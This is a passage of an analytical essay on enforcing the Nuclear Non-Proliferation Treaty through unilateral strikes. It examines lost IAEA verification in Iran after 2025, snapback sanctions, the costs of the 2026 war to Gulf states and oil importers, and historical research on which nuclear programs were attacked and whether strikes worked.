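Inspectors track uranium by weighing and sampling it, sealing its containers and filming the rooms where they are stored. As long as that record has no gaps, they can work out the present stock from the last count and the movements recorded since. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Before June 2025, its inspectors were at Iranian facilities almost daily. Its guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026), so by mid-November 2026 the agency had missed about seventeen in a row.

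Letting inspectors back in would not be enough to account for all of Iran's nuclear material. A missing container might be crushed under Fordow or hidden in a warehouse. The IAEA warned in November 2025 that the longer it went without verifying the stock, the greater the risk that it could never give its usual assurance about Iran's declared material (IAEA 2025). Inspectors would have to dig through the ruins, compare what they found with Iranian records, and accept that some doubt would always remain.

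How long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb depends more on whether Iran can still get to its enriched uranium and has working centrifuges than on how badly the bombed sites were damaged. If all the 60% enriched uranium is under rubble and Iran has no working centrifuges, it is probably years from a weapon. If Iran moved a tenth of the stock before the strikes and has one small undiscovered enrichment plant, it could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, although it would still have to build the weapon. The satellite images published so far can't show which of these is true.

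The value of a delay also depends on what Iran would otherwise have done. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had more enriched uranium than any other state without one. If Iran's leaders would have stayed close to a bomb indefinitely without building it, the strikes only increased the time they would have needed if they had changed their minds. The strikes may also have given them a stronger reason to build one, as the attack on Osirak seems to have done for Saddam. Israel argues that Iran was so close to a weapon that its leaders could have decided to build one and finished before anyone could stop them. This argument is supported by how little enrichment work remained, about 1% of the total.

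Losing the inspectors also makes the states watching Iran more nervous. In Bas and Coe's model, a lack of new information can by itself raise those states' estimate of how far a program has advanced, and inspectors were the best source of evidence that Iran's had not. By driving them out, the June strikes may have made it harder for Iran to reassure other states, even if it had stopped all nuclear work.

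Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Satellite images from March and April showed damage at several nuclear sites, and an attack on 29 March badly damaged a heavy-water plant at Khondab, according to the IAEA report that Tabnak published. In October 2026, Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites bombed in either year, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The apparent lack of rebuilding can't be attributed to the June 2025 strikes alone, because the later bombing may have left Iran unable to rebuild, or Iran may have been unwilling to put new equipment where more bombs were likely to fall.

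Only the eight months between the two wars can test the effect of the June strikes alone. Iran produced no known weapon in that time. The IAEA saw activity at Natanz and Fordow but did not know its purpose, and could not confirm whether Iran was enriching uranium. Almost every estimate in the table, including the DIA's, would predict no weapon within eight months, because restoring some enrichment would not by itself have produced one.

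### Sanctions after the bombs

After the strikes, the United States and its European allies kept seeking collective punishment of Iran because the uranium had survived and inspectors could not see it. By contrast, Israel's success at Al Kibar had weakened the case for punishing Syria.

On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the snapback clause of the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. This started a 30-day period, after which the old UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning without the Council's agreement. The Baruch Plan had proposed in 1946 that no country be able to veto punishment for violations, and the snapback clause did roughly the same for Iran alone, for a limited time.

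Russia and China failed to win enough votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. Castanet reports that the sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalize work on ballistic missiles. Formally, this was joint punishment of a treaty violator, but Russia and China refuse to recognize it, which has weakened its enforcement.

The European governments complained mainly that Iran had not entered direct talks with the United States, resumed full cooperation with the IAEA or accounted for its near-weapons-grade uranium. The bombing had helped to cause at least the last two problems. But even before Israel attacked, the Europeans had been threatening to use the snapback clause, which was due to expire in October 2025, so they might well have used it without a war. The strikes did change their grounds for using it, adding Iran's treatment of the bombed sites to the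 old questions about undeclared material.

Iran reduced the inspectors' access in stages. On 2 July 2025 its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and parliament justified the law partly by the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September he and Iran's foreign minister signed a deal in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites.

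Iran stopped carrying out the Cairo deal when the UN sanctions returned. It cancelled the deal after the IAEA Board demanded details of its uranium stock on 20 November, according to Davenport (2025) in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. By February 2026, inspectors had still visited nearly every undamaged facility at least once. After the second war began, they had access only to the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors had not entered any of the seven sites attacked in June 2025 since those strikes, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*.

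Countries still punished Iran collectively after the unilateral strikes, with sanctions within four months and a referral to the Security Council within fifteen. Iran responded to each new round of pressure by letting inspectors see less, though it could have responded differently.

The United States and Iran came closest to settling what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium on 17 June 2026, when Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum towards a final agreement under which Iran would dilute it on site, with the IAEA watching. Dilution under inspection would have dealt with the uranium that the bombing had failed to eliminate, though supporters of the strikes can argue that force brought Iran to make the offer. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July, and the uranium remained unverified.

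On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear program, soon replied that the agency must condemn the American and Israeli strikes before asking to see the bombed sites, according to JNS. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes Iran's ambassador in Vienna on the IAEA Board's "deadly silence", which he contrasted with the condemnations that followed Israel's attack on Osirak.

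He has a point about the double standard. In 1981 the Board condemned Israel within days. After June 2025 it passed several resolutions against Iran and none against the attackers, although Grossi told it that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the IAEA's Statute. Iraq was in good standing with the inspectors in 1981, and Iran was not in 2025. That difference helps explain the Board's not condemning the attackers, but it is a weaker justification, because a state's breach of its safeguards agreement does not make bombing its facilities lawful.

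Iran also has a practical reason to keep the location of its uranium secret. If it tells the IAEA and the information leaks, its enemies will know where to strike. The United States gave Iran more reason to worry about leaks in November 2026, when it offered up to $20 million for information about the program. Grossi promised to protect whatever Iran told the agency, but he can't guarantee that nobody will bomb the sites.

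This fear does not excuse everything Iran has withheld. Its safeguards agreement requires a special report on its nuclear material after an event such as an attack, and Iran could write one without inspectors entering a dangerous bombed site. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which they had visited after the June 2025 strikes. If Iran wanted to show that it had diverted nothing, it could have started by letting them back in.

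## Does the striking state bear the cost alone?

On 17 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, a German television reporter interviewed Chancellor Friedrich Merz at the G7 summit in Canada. When she used the expression "dirty work", he thanked her for it and said, "This is the dirty work that Israel is doing for all of us." He expressed the greatest respect for the courage of Israel's army and government. He argued that Germany too was a victim of Iran's rulers, citing the armed groups they backed and the drones they had supplied to Russia.

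Few leaders have described their own country's free riding so openly. If Merz was right, Israel was doing something that Germany and many other countries wanted done, at its own risk, while they watched. By calling the work "dirty", he also implied that Israel would take the blame.

Politicians from the Left Party and from the Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partners, objected. Jan van Aken, one of the Left Party's leaders, said that Merz was mocking the victims of war. Others complained that a German chancellor had praised an attack that many specialists in international law considered illegal because Iran had not been about to attack Israel. Neither objection settles whether Germany benefited, but Merz's remark did leave out the Iranian dead, and in it he treated a possible breach of the UN Charter as an unpleasant chore.

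Merz also assumed that Israel alone would bear the consequences of its strikes. That was partly true in June 2025 but badly wrong for the war that began eight months later.

### The bill for June 2025

Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel during the twelve-day war, killing about 30 people. Iran's government reported about 1,060 deaths in Iran. Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRANA), a group based in the United States, counted 1,190 and identified 436 of them as civilians. By the government's count, about 35 people died in Iran for each person who died in Israel.

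The United States and Jordan helped defend Israel. American crews stationed in Israel fired between 100 and 150 THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, according to press reports. That was perhaps a quarter of the American stock. At about $12.7 million each, the interceptors cost between $1.3 billion and $1.9 billion. American warships also fired interceptors, and Jordan shot down Iranian missiles and drones that crossed its airspace.

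On 23 June, Iran answered the American bombing by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, which had taken no part in the bombing. Iran gave warning, and the one missile that got through damaged a communications dome but killed no one. Oil rose from about $70 a barrel to about $80 during the war and fell back as soon as the ceasefire took hold.

So the war did little harm to countries outside it, and German drivers would hardly have noticed a change in fuel prices. Israel and the United States shared the military cost, and Iranians suffered most of the deaths. A government that had watched only this war could reasonably have concluded that a strike on a nuclear program does very little harm to uninvolved countries.

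### How the next war reached the neighbours

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran attacked American allies around the Gulf as well as Israel and American bases, and later targeted commercial data centres too. It also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that had carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain, which had not started the war, eventually attacked Iran in return. The UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states but not the strikes that had provoked them.

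Several ceasefires failed to reopen the strait for good. A two-week truce began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad broke down within days and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. President Trump then extended the truce indefinitely. The memorandum of 17 June was supposed to lift both blockades. Five days later, Iran had again declared the strait closed while its negotiators were meeting the Americans in Switzerland, according to The Straits Times' *US-Iran talks continue amid Hormuz closure and Trump threats* (2026). The two sides restored the truce on 28 June, but it collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to keep talking, The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reported. In October the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, launched a wave of drones and missiles at Saudi Arabia.

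By early December neither side had given way. Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said on 4 December that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The White House insists that the shipping lanes are open. The ship-tracking company Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November. American forces had by then turned back 163 ships under the blockade. They said in November that it had prevented Iran from exporting more than $30 billion worth of crude oil.

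Some diplomacy continued. Iran's president said on the day of Rezaei's statement that his country was "ready for dialogue", according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*. An Iranian ambassador cited in Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* said that the two mediators were carrying messages between Iran and the United States and that Tehran was reviewing their proposals. He did not say what the proposals contained.

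### Soldiers, barrels and growth

The American military's bill kept growing after the main bombing ended in April. The Congressional Budget Office put it at $38 billion up to 1 August. Stewart (2026), in *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*, reported a new Pentagon estimate in late October, more than a quarter above the July one. A Pentagon official told Congress that the total had reached $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran war has cost US more than $48 billion, Pentagon official says*. If the Budget Office and the Pentagon counted the same way, about a fifth of the money went on operations after 1 August, when a large fleet was enforcing the blockade.

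These totals cover munitions, replacement equipment and operations. They exclude repairs to American bases in the region, although Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026) describes the damage there as widespread. They also exclude spending by Israel and the Gulf states.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, found that the world produced an average of eight million fewer barrels of oil a day from March to September 2026 than a year earlier, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Over those 214 days, the shortfall adds up to about 1.7 billion barrels, or nearly 17 days of world consumption.

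Supply then began to recover despite the attacks on tankers. Gulf exports in October were 26% below their pre-war level, so much oil was still passing through the strait, even allowing for what left by pipeline. Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026) reports that a benchmark North Sea crude fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 in mid-November. Diesel in Europe still cost 77% more than before the war, though part of that increase came from Ukrainian attacks that reduced Russia's refining.

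The oil surplus came about partly because people were using less. The IEA expects world demand to fall by 2.7 million barrels a day in 2026, according to WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026). Some of that drop comes from factories closing early or families driving less because fuel is too expensive.

World growth has held up better than many people feared. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) forecast 3.1% growth for the year, assuming the war would stay limited. The war dragged on, but in October the IMF was still forecasting 3.1%, down from 3.5% in 2025. It credits much of this to heavy investment in artificial intelligence. Governments and companies also drew down their oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut consumption. Without those measures, growth would have fallen to 2.5%, an IMF official says in Business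 Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

Economies near the fighting face far larger losses than the world average shows. The IMF expects Kuwait's economy to shrink by 16.7% in 2026, Iraq's by 16% and Qatar's by 15.6%. It expects Iran's to shrink by 7.6%, less than half as much, although Iran is the country the United States and Israel set out to punish. In July the IMF expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 1.7%, but by October it forecast a 3.3% contraction. Its forecast for the United States stayed at 2.3% growth.

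Farther away, the damage depends on what a country buys and sells. Thai PBS World's *IMF upgrades global growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) explains that poorer countries that import energy and have no part in the AI boom are the most exposed. South Korea and Taiwan also import nearly all their oil, but they sell the hardware AI companies want.

The table lists these losses next to what supporters of the war say each group gained. Death counts are as of autumn 2026 unless another date is given, and none is final.

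| Group | Costs of the 2026 war | Benefits claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The strikers | 73 dead in Israel; 23 American dead by the Pentagon's count; $48.3 billion in American military spending by 13 November | A weaker enemy that is further from a bomb |
| The population of Iran | 3,636 dead by 7 April according to HRANA, at least 1,701 of them civilians; economy forecast to shrink by 7.6% | Freedom from a repressive government, which is still in power |
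| The six Arab Gulf monarchies | 75 dead; damaged cities and bases; lost exports; deep recessions in Kuwait and Qatar | No nuclear-armed neighbour |
| Oil importers | Expensive fuel, higher inflation and slower growth, worst in poor countries outside the AI boom | Less risk of a nuclear war or arms race in a region that supplies their oil |

### Who paid

Israelis and Americans make up about 1% of the people killed in the war. The lowest overall count is a little over 9,000 dead, and 96 of them died in Israel or in American service. The overall count includes Lebanon and Yemen, where the war revived older conflicts that might have flared up anyway. Lebanon's health ministry counts 4,386 dead, more than Iran's health ministry counts in Iran. Without Lebanon and Yemen, the Israeli and American share is still just under 3%.

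Strikes can also kill people who had no part in the violation. An American missile strike on the first day killed 156 people, 120 of them pupils, at an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, according to independent investigations. None of them had any part in Iran's decisions about uranium. A defender of treaty enforcement could argue that a violator's losses are its punishment and shouldn't be counted as harm to an innocent party. That is a fair argument about centrifuges, and perhaps about the officials who ordered them, but it doesn't apply to the people killed at the school.

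The Gulf monarchies are a better test of the premise, since they were neither strikers nor targets when the war began. About as many people died there as in Israel. They also bore a much heavier financial burden relative to output than the United States, whose $48.3 billion in war spending is roughly 0.16% of its annual output. Kuwait stands to lose about a hundred times that share of its own output. The comparison is rough because war spending isn't the same as lost output, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

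Iran couldn't do much harm to the United States itself, so it spread the damage by attacking countries that Washington wanted to protect and driving up a price that American voters pay. North Korea relied on a similar threat to Seoul in 1994. Any target can do the same if it can reach something that the striking state's friends depend on, even if those friends didn't approve of the strike.

A few bystanders gained. The IEA expects the United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana to pump a combined 1.6 million more barrels a day this year, and they have been selling at high prices. American refineries have been running at high rates to profit from the shortage. But these gains come from other countries' losses, and they have little to do with the shared safety Merz had in mind, since they would have been just as large if the bombing had done nothing to Iran's nuclear program.

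In the earlier example with six states, a strike that harmed each bystander by 20 left all five worse off, though the striker still gained. The Gulf states may be in that position, depending on how much they value a weaker Iran, which they have reasons not to disclose. Their conduct in late 2026 gives some indication. Newsday's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a security official as saying that American allies in the region worked around the clock to prevent another attack that Israel was considering. A diplomat said that European officials joined in because they feared a jump in energy prices that winter. Governments that expected to benefit from a strike without being harmed by it would have let Israel go ahead.

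Seventeen months after Merz's remark, some of the people he called "all of us" were trying to stop the work. That doesn't prove they regretted the first attack, because a state that has already lost much of its oil income has good reason to oppose a second round even if it welcomed the first.

### How much of this was treaty enforcement?

American aims in the 2026 war included keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon, overthrowing its government, responding to its massacre of protesters that winter and taking its oil. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open until the war began, became another. It would be unfair to attribute the whole cost of the war to enforcing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but any estimate of the treaty's share would be arbitrary, because the same aircraft and the same weeks of bombing served several aims at once.

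One can still set rough limits on the harm to bystanders. If only the June 2025 war counts as enforcement, the harm was small: a brief rise in the oil price and one damaged dome in Qatar. If everything since then also counts, the harm includes the worst loss of oil supply on record. The true amount lies between these limits, which are very far apart.

The lower limit has some support. In June 2025 Iran gave warning before it fired at Qatar and left the Strait of Hormuz open, perhaps because its rulers expected to survive if they kept the fighting limited. In February 2026 Iran's enemies killed the supreme leader on the first day and talked of removing the other rulers. A government that expects to be destroyed has little reason to spare its neighbours. On this reading, the attempt at regime change caused most of the spillover costs, and a strike confined to nuclear sites would have caused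 far fewer.

The June 2025 campaign also went beyond nuclear targets. Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran's judiciary counted at least 71 dead. The two wars are also hard to separate because the first left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for and the IAEA without most of its access, so the nuclear question was still open when the second began. If a limited strike tends to leave a problem that later seems to call for a larger strike, some of the harm from the larger strike should be attributed to the limited one.

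A state that enforces a treaty by itself also chooses what else to fight for, and the other members can't limit its aims. Kuwait, for example, could not tell the United States to bomb only Iran's centrifuges and spare the supreme leader. Joint punishment is slow partly because the states involved have to agree on its purpose, but a Security Council resolution can at least set a written limit on the action.

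### Would a nuclear-armed Iran have cost more?

Defenders of both wars compare these losses with the harm that a nuclear-armed Iran might do. Iran could close the strait and attack its neighbours while its nuclear weapons deterred any serious reply. Other states might also build bombs. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. A nuclear war in the region could kill more people in a day than the 2026 war has killed in nine months.

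The argument is sound if its numbers are right. Let W be everything that the war costs the countries that didn't start it, D the harm they would suffer from a nuclear-armed Iran, and d the amount by which the war lowers the probability of one. They are better off with the war if

d × D > W

Suppose the war reduced the chance of an Iranian bomb from 50% to 10%. Then d is 0.4, and the war was worthwhile for them if a nuclear-armed Iran would do more than two and a half times as much harm as the war. If it reduced the chance only from 50% to 40%, a nuclear-armed Iran would have to do more than ten times as much harm. If it persuaded Iran's new leaders that they need a bomb and so raised the chance, d is negative, and the war made things worse however terrible an Iranian bomb would be.

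Defenders usually concentrate on D because it is easy to make frightening, but most of the disagreement ought to be about d. The damage to Iran's program lowers the chance of a bomb, but the uranium may have survived, and Iran's leaders may want a bomb more now that they have seen what can happen to a country without one.

Iran's closure of the strait shows how much harm it could do under nuclear protection, as defenders say. But Iran did this harm without a nuclear weapon, and it had never closed the strait in decades of hostility before the attack of February 2026. A fair comparison would also weigh the war against some chance of a deal, not only against an Iranian bomb, because American and Iranian negotiators were holding talks when the bombing began. A deal would have done Kuwait almost no harm.

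### Asking Washington first

Neither Iraq nor Syria hit back after Israel bombed their reactors. An Israeli leader considering a strike on Iran has to plan for hundreds of missiles in return, and Israel relies on American help to stop them.

According to the Associated Press story, Netanyahu sought American permission in late November 2026 for a new strike. He offered to carry it out with Israeli forces alone but asked the United States to help defend Israel against the counterattack. The request met resistance in Washington, and he held off when Israel was "a step away" from attacking.

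Netanyahu's office called the story "total fake news" in a statement to CBS News. The account of his request comes from anonymous officials from two Middle Eastern countries. One of these officials had worked to prevent the strike and might have wanted to exaggerate the danger and his own success. Other parts of the story have better support. CBS News's own sources said in late November that Netanyahu's government was weighing new strikes. Trump said on the record that he had given no green light and that Israel should wait until it had a new government, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week after US objected*. Washington therefore fairly clearly opposed a strike at that moment. It is less certain that its refusal to help with defence stopped Netanyahu.

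A similar episode had occurred in June. Israel National News' *The jets were waiting* (2026) relays an Israeli press report that Trump, to protect the nuclear talks, pressed Netanyahu to call off a large retaliatory strike on Iran.

The willingness condition can show why help with defence matters so much. In the earlier example, the likely striker valued success at 100, had a 60% chance of achieving it and lost 40 by attacking. Suppose 20 of that cost comes from the attack itself, and the enemy's retaliation would do 60 of damage if nobody helped to stop it. If s is the share of this damage that a patron's defences prevent, the striker's expected gain is

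100 × 0.6 − 20 − 60 × (1 − s) = 60s − 20

If the patron stops two-thirds of the damage, the striker gains 20, as before. Without help, it loses 20, so it does not attack. It attacks only if the patron will stop more than a third of the damage. The patron's decision therefore determines whether the strike happens, even if the striker flies every aircraft itself.

If the patron values the program's destruction at 20, like the other states in the example, a 60% chance of success is worth 12 to it. If defending the striking state would use up interceptors and political support worth 30, the patron should refuse. In November 2026 a defence would have used up a lot of political support, because Trump's party had just lost control of Congress in an election that his opponents had fought partly on the war.

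A refusal to help deters a strike only if the striking state believes it. The United States would find it very hard to leave nearby interceptors unused while missiles hit Israeli cities, so an Israeli leader could gamble on its help, as with the American bombers in June 2025. A senior White House source told The Times of Israel that some people in Washington suspected Netanyahu of a similar gamble before Israel's 2025 strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar. They thought he had been deliberately vague so that Trump would not forbid it. That strike carried little risk of a missile barrage in reply, so Israel could do without American protection. An attack on Iran would depend much more on the United States being unwilling to withhold it.

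The patron's support can also make a state too willing to strike. When the United States pays for much of Israel's defence, an attack looks less burdensome to Israel than it really is, just as a bombing campaign does when Kuwait suffers the retaliation. Israeli leaders also have private reasons to strike that no treaty would recognise. Netanyahu's coalition had lost its majority in October, and another round of fighting might have let him form an emergency government and stay in office. His critics think he wanted the war for that reason. Begin, by contrast, feared that a successor would cancel the raid on Osirak.

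Replacing Netanyahu may not make Israel more independent of the United States. Gadi Eisenkot, the former military chief, was close to forming a new government in early December. He reportedly told Netanyahu that he would not back a strike that Israel hadn't coordinated with the United States (The Times of Israel, *Netanyahu backed off from striking Iran this week*). On 4 December Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its attacks once the new government was in place.

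## How often do strikes stop a program, and when has no state dared to strike?

Between 1942 and 2007, governments attacked nuclear facilities in states without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on four such states' programs: Nazi Germany's, Iraq's, Iran's and Syria's. Governments also considered attacking programs in Israel, China, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Of these six, only Israel's was attacked. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the Dimona plant in 1991, when Israel probably already had nuclear weapons, but none landed near it. If a treaty relies on individual states to enforce it with strikes, some state must be willing to attack the harder targets too, and those strikes must work.

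### Which programs draw an attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In their statistical tests, such cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply.

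Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006. A positive number means that an attack or a serious plan is more likely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the analysis with the original data and code, according to a public record of attempts to reproduce the study. Their rerun confirms the calculation but can't confirm the judgments about which governments had "seriously considered" an attack.

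The study found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation holds states back. In their 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states accept serious consequences when a program threatens them enough. But Fuhrmann's survey of the cases reports that fear of the military consequences helped keep the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation. The findings may differ because the data include plans as well as strikes. A government that planned an attack and then abandoned it out of fear still counts as having considered one, so the data are better evidence of which programs alarm governments than of what stops governments at the last moment.

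None of these factors is a treaty violation. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India built or considered building bombs. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors. Fuhrmann also calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. If enforcement depends on one state's willingness to strike, that state will target its enemies, and friendly violators will have little to fear.

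### What counts as success

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's bomb. They count any use of force by a state against a facility related to a nuclear weapons program if it was meant to delay the weapon. That purpose can be hard to establish. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr in the 1980s, but Fuhrmann describes those raids as part of a wider campaign against economic targets.

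Peacetime attacks delayed programs modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The strikes that worked came well before the target was close to a weapon, when international law supports them least. In Bas and Coe's model, by contrast, the state watching a program usually waits until a weapon seems near. Waiting makes the state less likely to bomb a harmless program, but by then the program may have too many sites to destroy.

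Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, was more pessimistic and judged limited strikes generally ineffective. He counted an attack as successful only if it substantially delayed the weapon compared with what would have happened without the attack. He included attacks on chemical and biological programs, as well as invasions meant to overthrow a government.

Whether a strike succeeded can depend on the definition of success. On 17 January 1993, for example, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an Iraqi plant linked to electromagnetic uranium enrichment. Fuhrmann writes that the missiles significantly curtailed that work. Reiter counts the attack as a failure because Iraq's program was already dormant. Both can be right, since a strike can wreck equipment that was never going to produce a bomb.

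Reiter says much the same about the Allied attacks on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material used in some reactors. British commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942, and bombers set back its production by a few months in November 1943. But German scientists had made errors that would probably have kept them from building a bomb before the war ended anyway.

Poor intelligence explains many of these wasted strikes. In July 1949 the CIA expected no Soviet bomb before mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Targets have also learned to hide their weapons programs. During the 1991 Gulf War the US-led coalition made almost a thousand air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities, and mostly hit what it aimed at. US government auditors later found that it had struck only a tiny fraction of the nuclear sites,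 because Iraq had dispersed and concealed them after losing Osirak.

An invasion avoids the need to find every building, since a new government can open them all. Reiter accepts that invasion sometimes works. He also reports 2,205 American military deaths in Iraq up to January 2006, and $207.5 billion appropriated for the war from 2003 to 2005.

### The programs that nobody bombed

A simple comparison makes strikes look far more effective than Reiter's review does. Fuhrmann lists four programs as bombed, and none of them is known to have produced a nuclear weapon. Other states considered attacking the six programs in the table but never did, and all six belonged to countries that have had nuclear weapons.

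| Program | Who considered an attack | What became of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Egypt in 1967, possibly with Soviet help | Probably an arsenal, which Israel has never confirmed |
| China | The United States in the early 1960s; the Soviet Union in 1969 | First test in 1964 |
| South Africa | The Soviet Union in the 1970s | A secret arsenal, given up in the early 1990s |
| Pakistan | India in the 1980s, with Israel | First tests in 1998 |
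| India | Pakistan in 1984 | First test in 1974, before the Pakistani plan |
| North Korea | South Korea in 1991; the United States in 1994 | First test in 2006 |

The comparison is misleading because governments didn't choose their targets at random. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was about to build a weapon. Iraq's program then ended after the country lost a war, and Syria's had little chance to revive before civil war began. Governments tended to spare programs that were better hidden or better protected, or that belonged to states that could retaliate forcefully.

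The success rate of past strikes can mislead because governments choose which programs to strike. Suppose there are ten weapons programs. For five of them, a strike has a 70% chance of success and would bring little retaliation. For the rest, it has a 20% chance and could start a large war. If governments strike only the first five, they succeed 70% of the time on average. If they struck all ten, the average would be 45%. Anyone who used the 70% rate to predict the result of attacking one of the remaining programs would estimate 3.5 times the true chance of success.

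Selection can also bias the record the other way. If states strike only the programs that frighten them most, they may be choosing unusually determined opponents, and the record would understate what bombing could do to a half-hearted program. The importance of past conflict in Fuhrmann and Kreps's results gives this some support. But a half-hearted program may not need bombing at all. Reiter cites a count of 21 states that voluntarily gave up nuclear weapons or the ambition to have them, and the table leaves out most of these because nobody seriously planned to attack them. A treaty most needs an enforcer against determined violators with good defences, and the record of successful strikes is least useful for predicting what would happen in those cases.

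### China and Pakistan

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and in the early 1960s his administration considered attacking China's nuclear program, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Fuhrmann reports that officials decided against an attack partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. Even a limited strike on a country that size also risked a much larger war. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to Reiter, the CIA had predicted a day earlier that the test was six to eight months away, so a government that planned to strike at the last safe moment would have acted too late.

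Five years later the Soviet Union considered attacking China during a border crisis. By then China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union held back too. Leaving China alone had milder consequences than Kennedy had feared. In 1963 he predicted ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 to 25 in the following decade. Reiter counted only ten by 2005, even including South Africa, which had given up its arsenal, and the undeclared nuclear powers.

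*Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova, 2025) mentions American plans in the 1970s, and Indian and Israeli plans in 1984, to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. India came closest when its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid, but India called it off at the last minute. Her son Rajiv took up the idea again in 1986–87, and both leaders wanted Israel to join.

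Fuhrmann thinks an Indian raid on Kahuta might well have led to a full war with Pakistan, whose officials considered attacking India's own nuclear plants in 1984. Indian officials also feared that "the international community would condemn us", a worry that hadn't stopped Israel from striking Iraq in 1981. Reiter argues that the United States ruled out force because of its long alliance with Pakistan.

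Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and investigators later learned that its scientists had been selling nuclear knowledge and materials to other countries for years. India had no reason to count that harm to others when it decided whether to bomb Kahuta. Kahuta may have been a case like the earlier example with six states, in which a striker could be too cautious because most of the benefit would go to others. Bombing it wouldn't have enforced the NPT, though, because neither India nor Pakistan had joined. China hadn't broken the treaty in 1964 either, because governments didn't sign it until 1968.

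### North Korea, 1994

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its plutonium figures. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It had been caught in a breach, it had a known reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States wanted its program stopped. William Perry, the American defense secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it".

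The US military doubted that an attack would work. Reiter reports that as early as 1993 the Air Force opposed air strikes because American intelligence might not know about important parts of the program. North Korea also buried facilities deep underground in narrow valleys, where the best American bunker-busting bomb of the time was of limited use. Bombs could have destroyed the Yongbyon reactor, but not the plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden.

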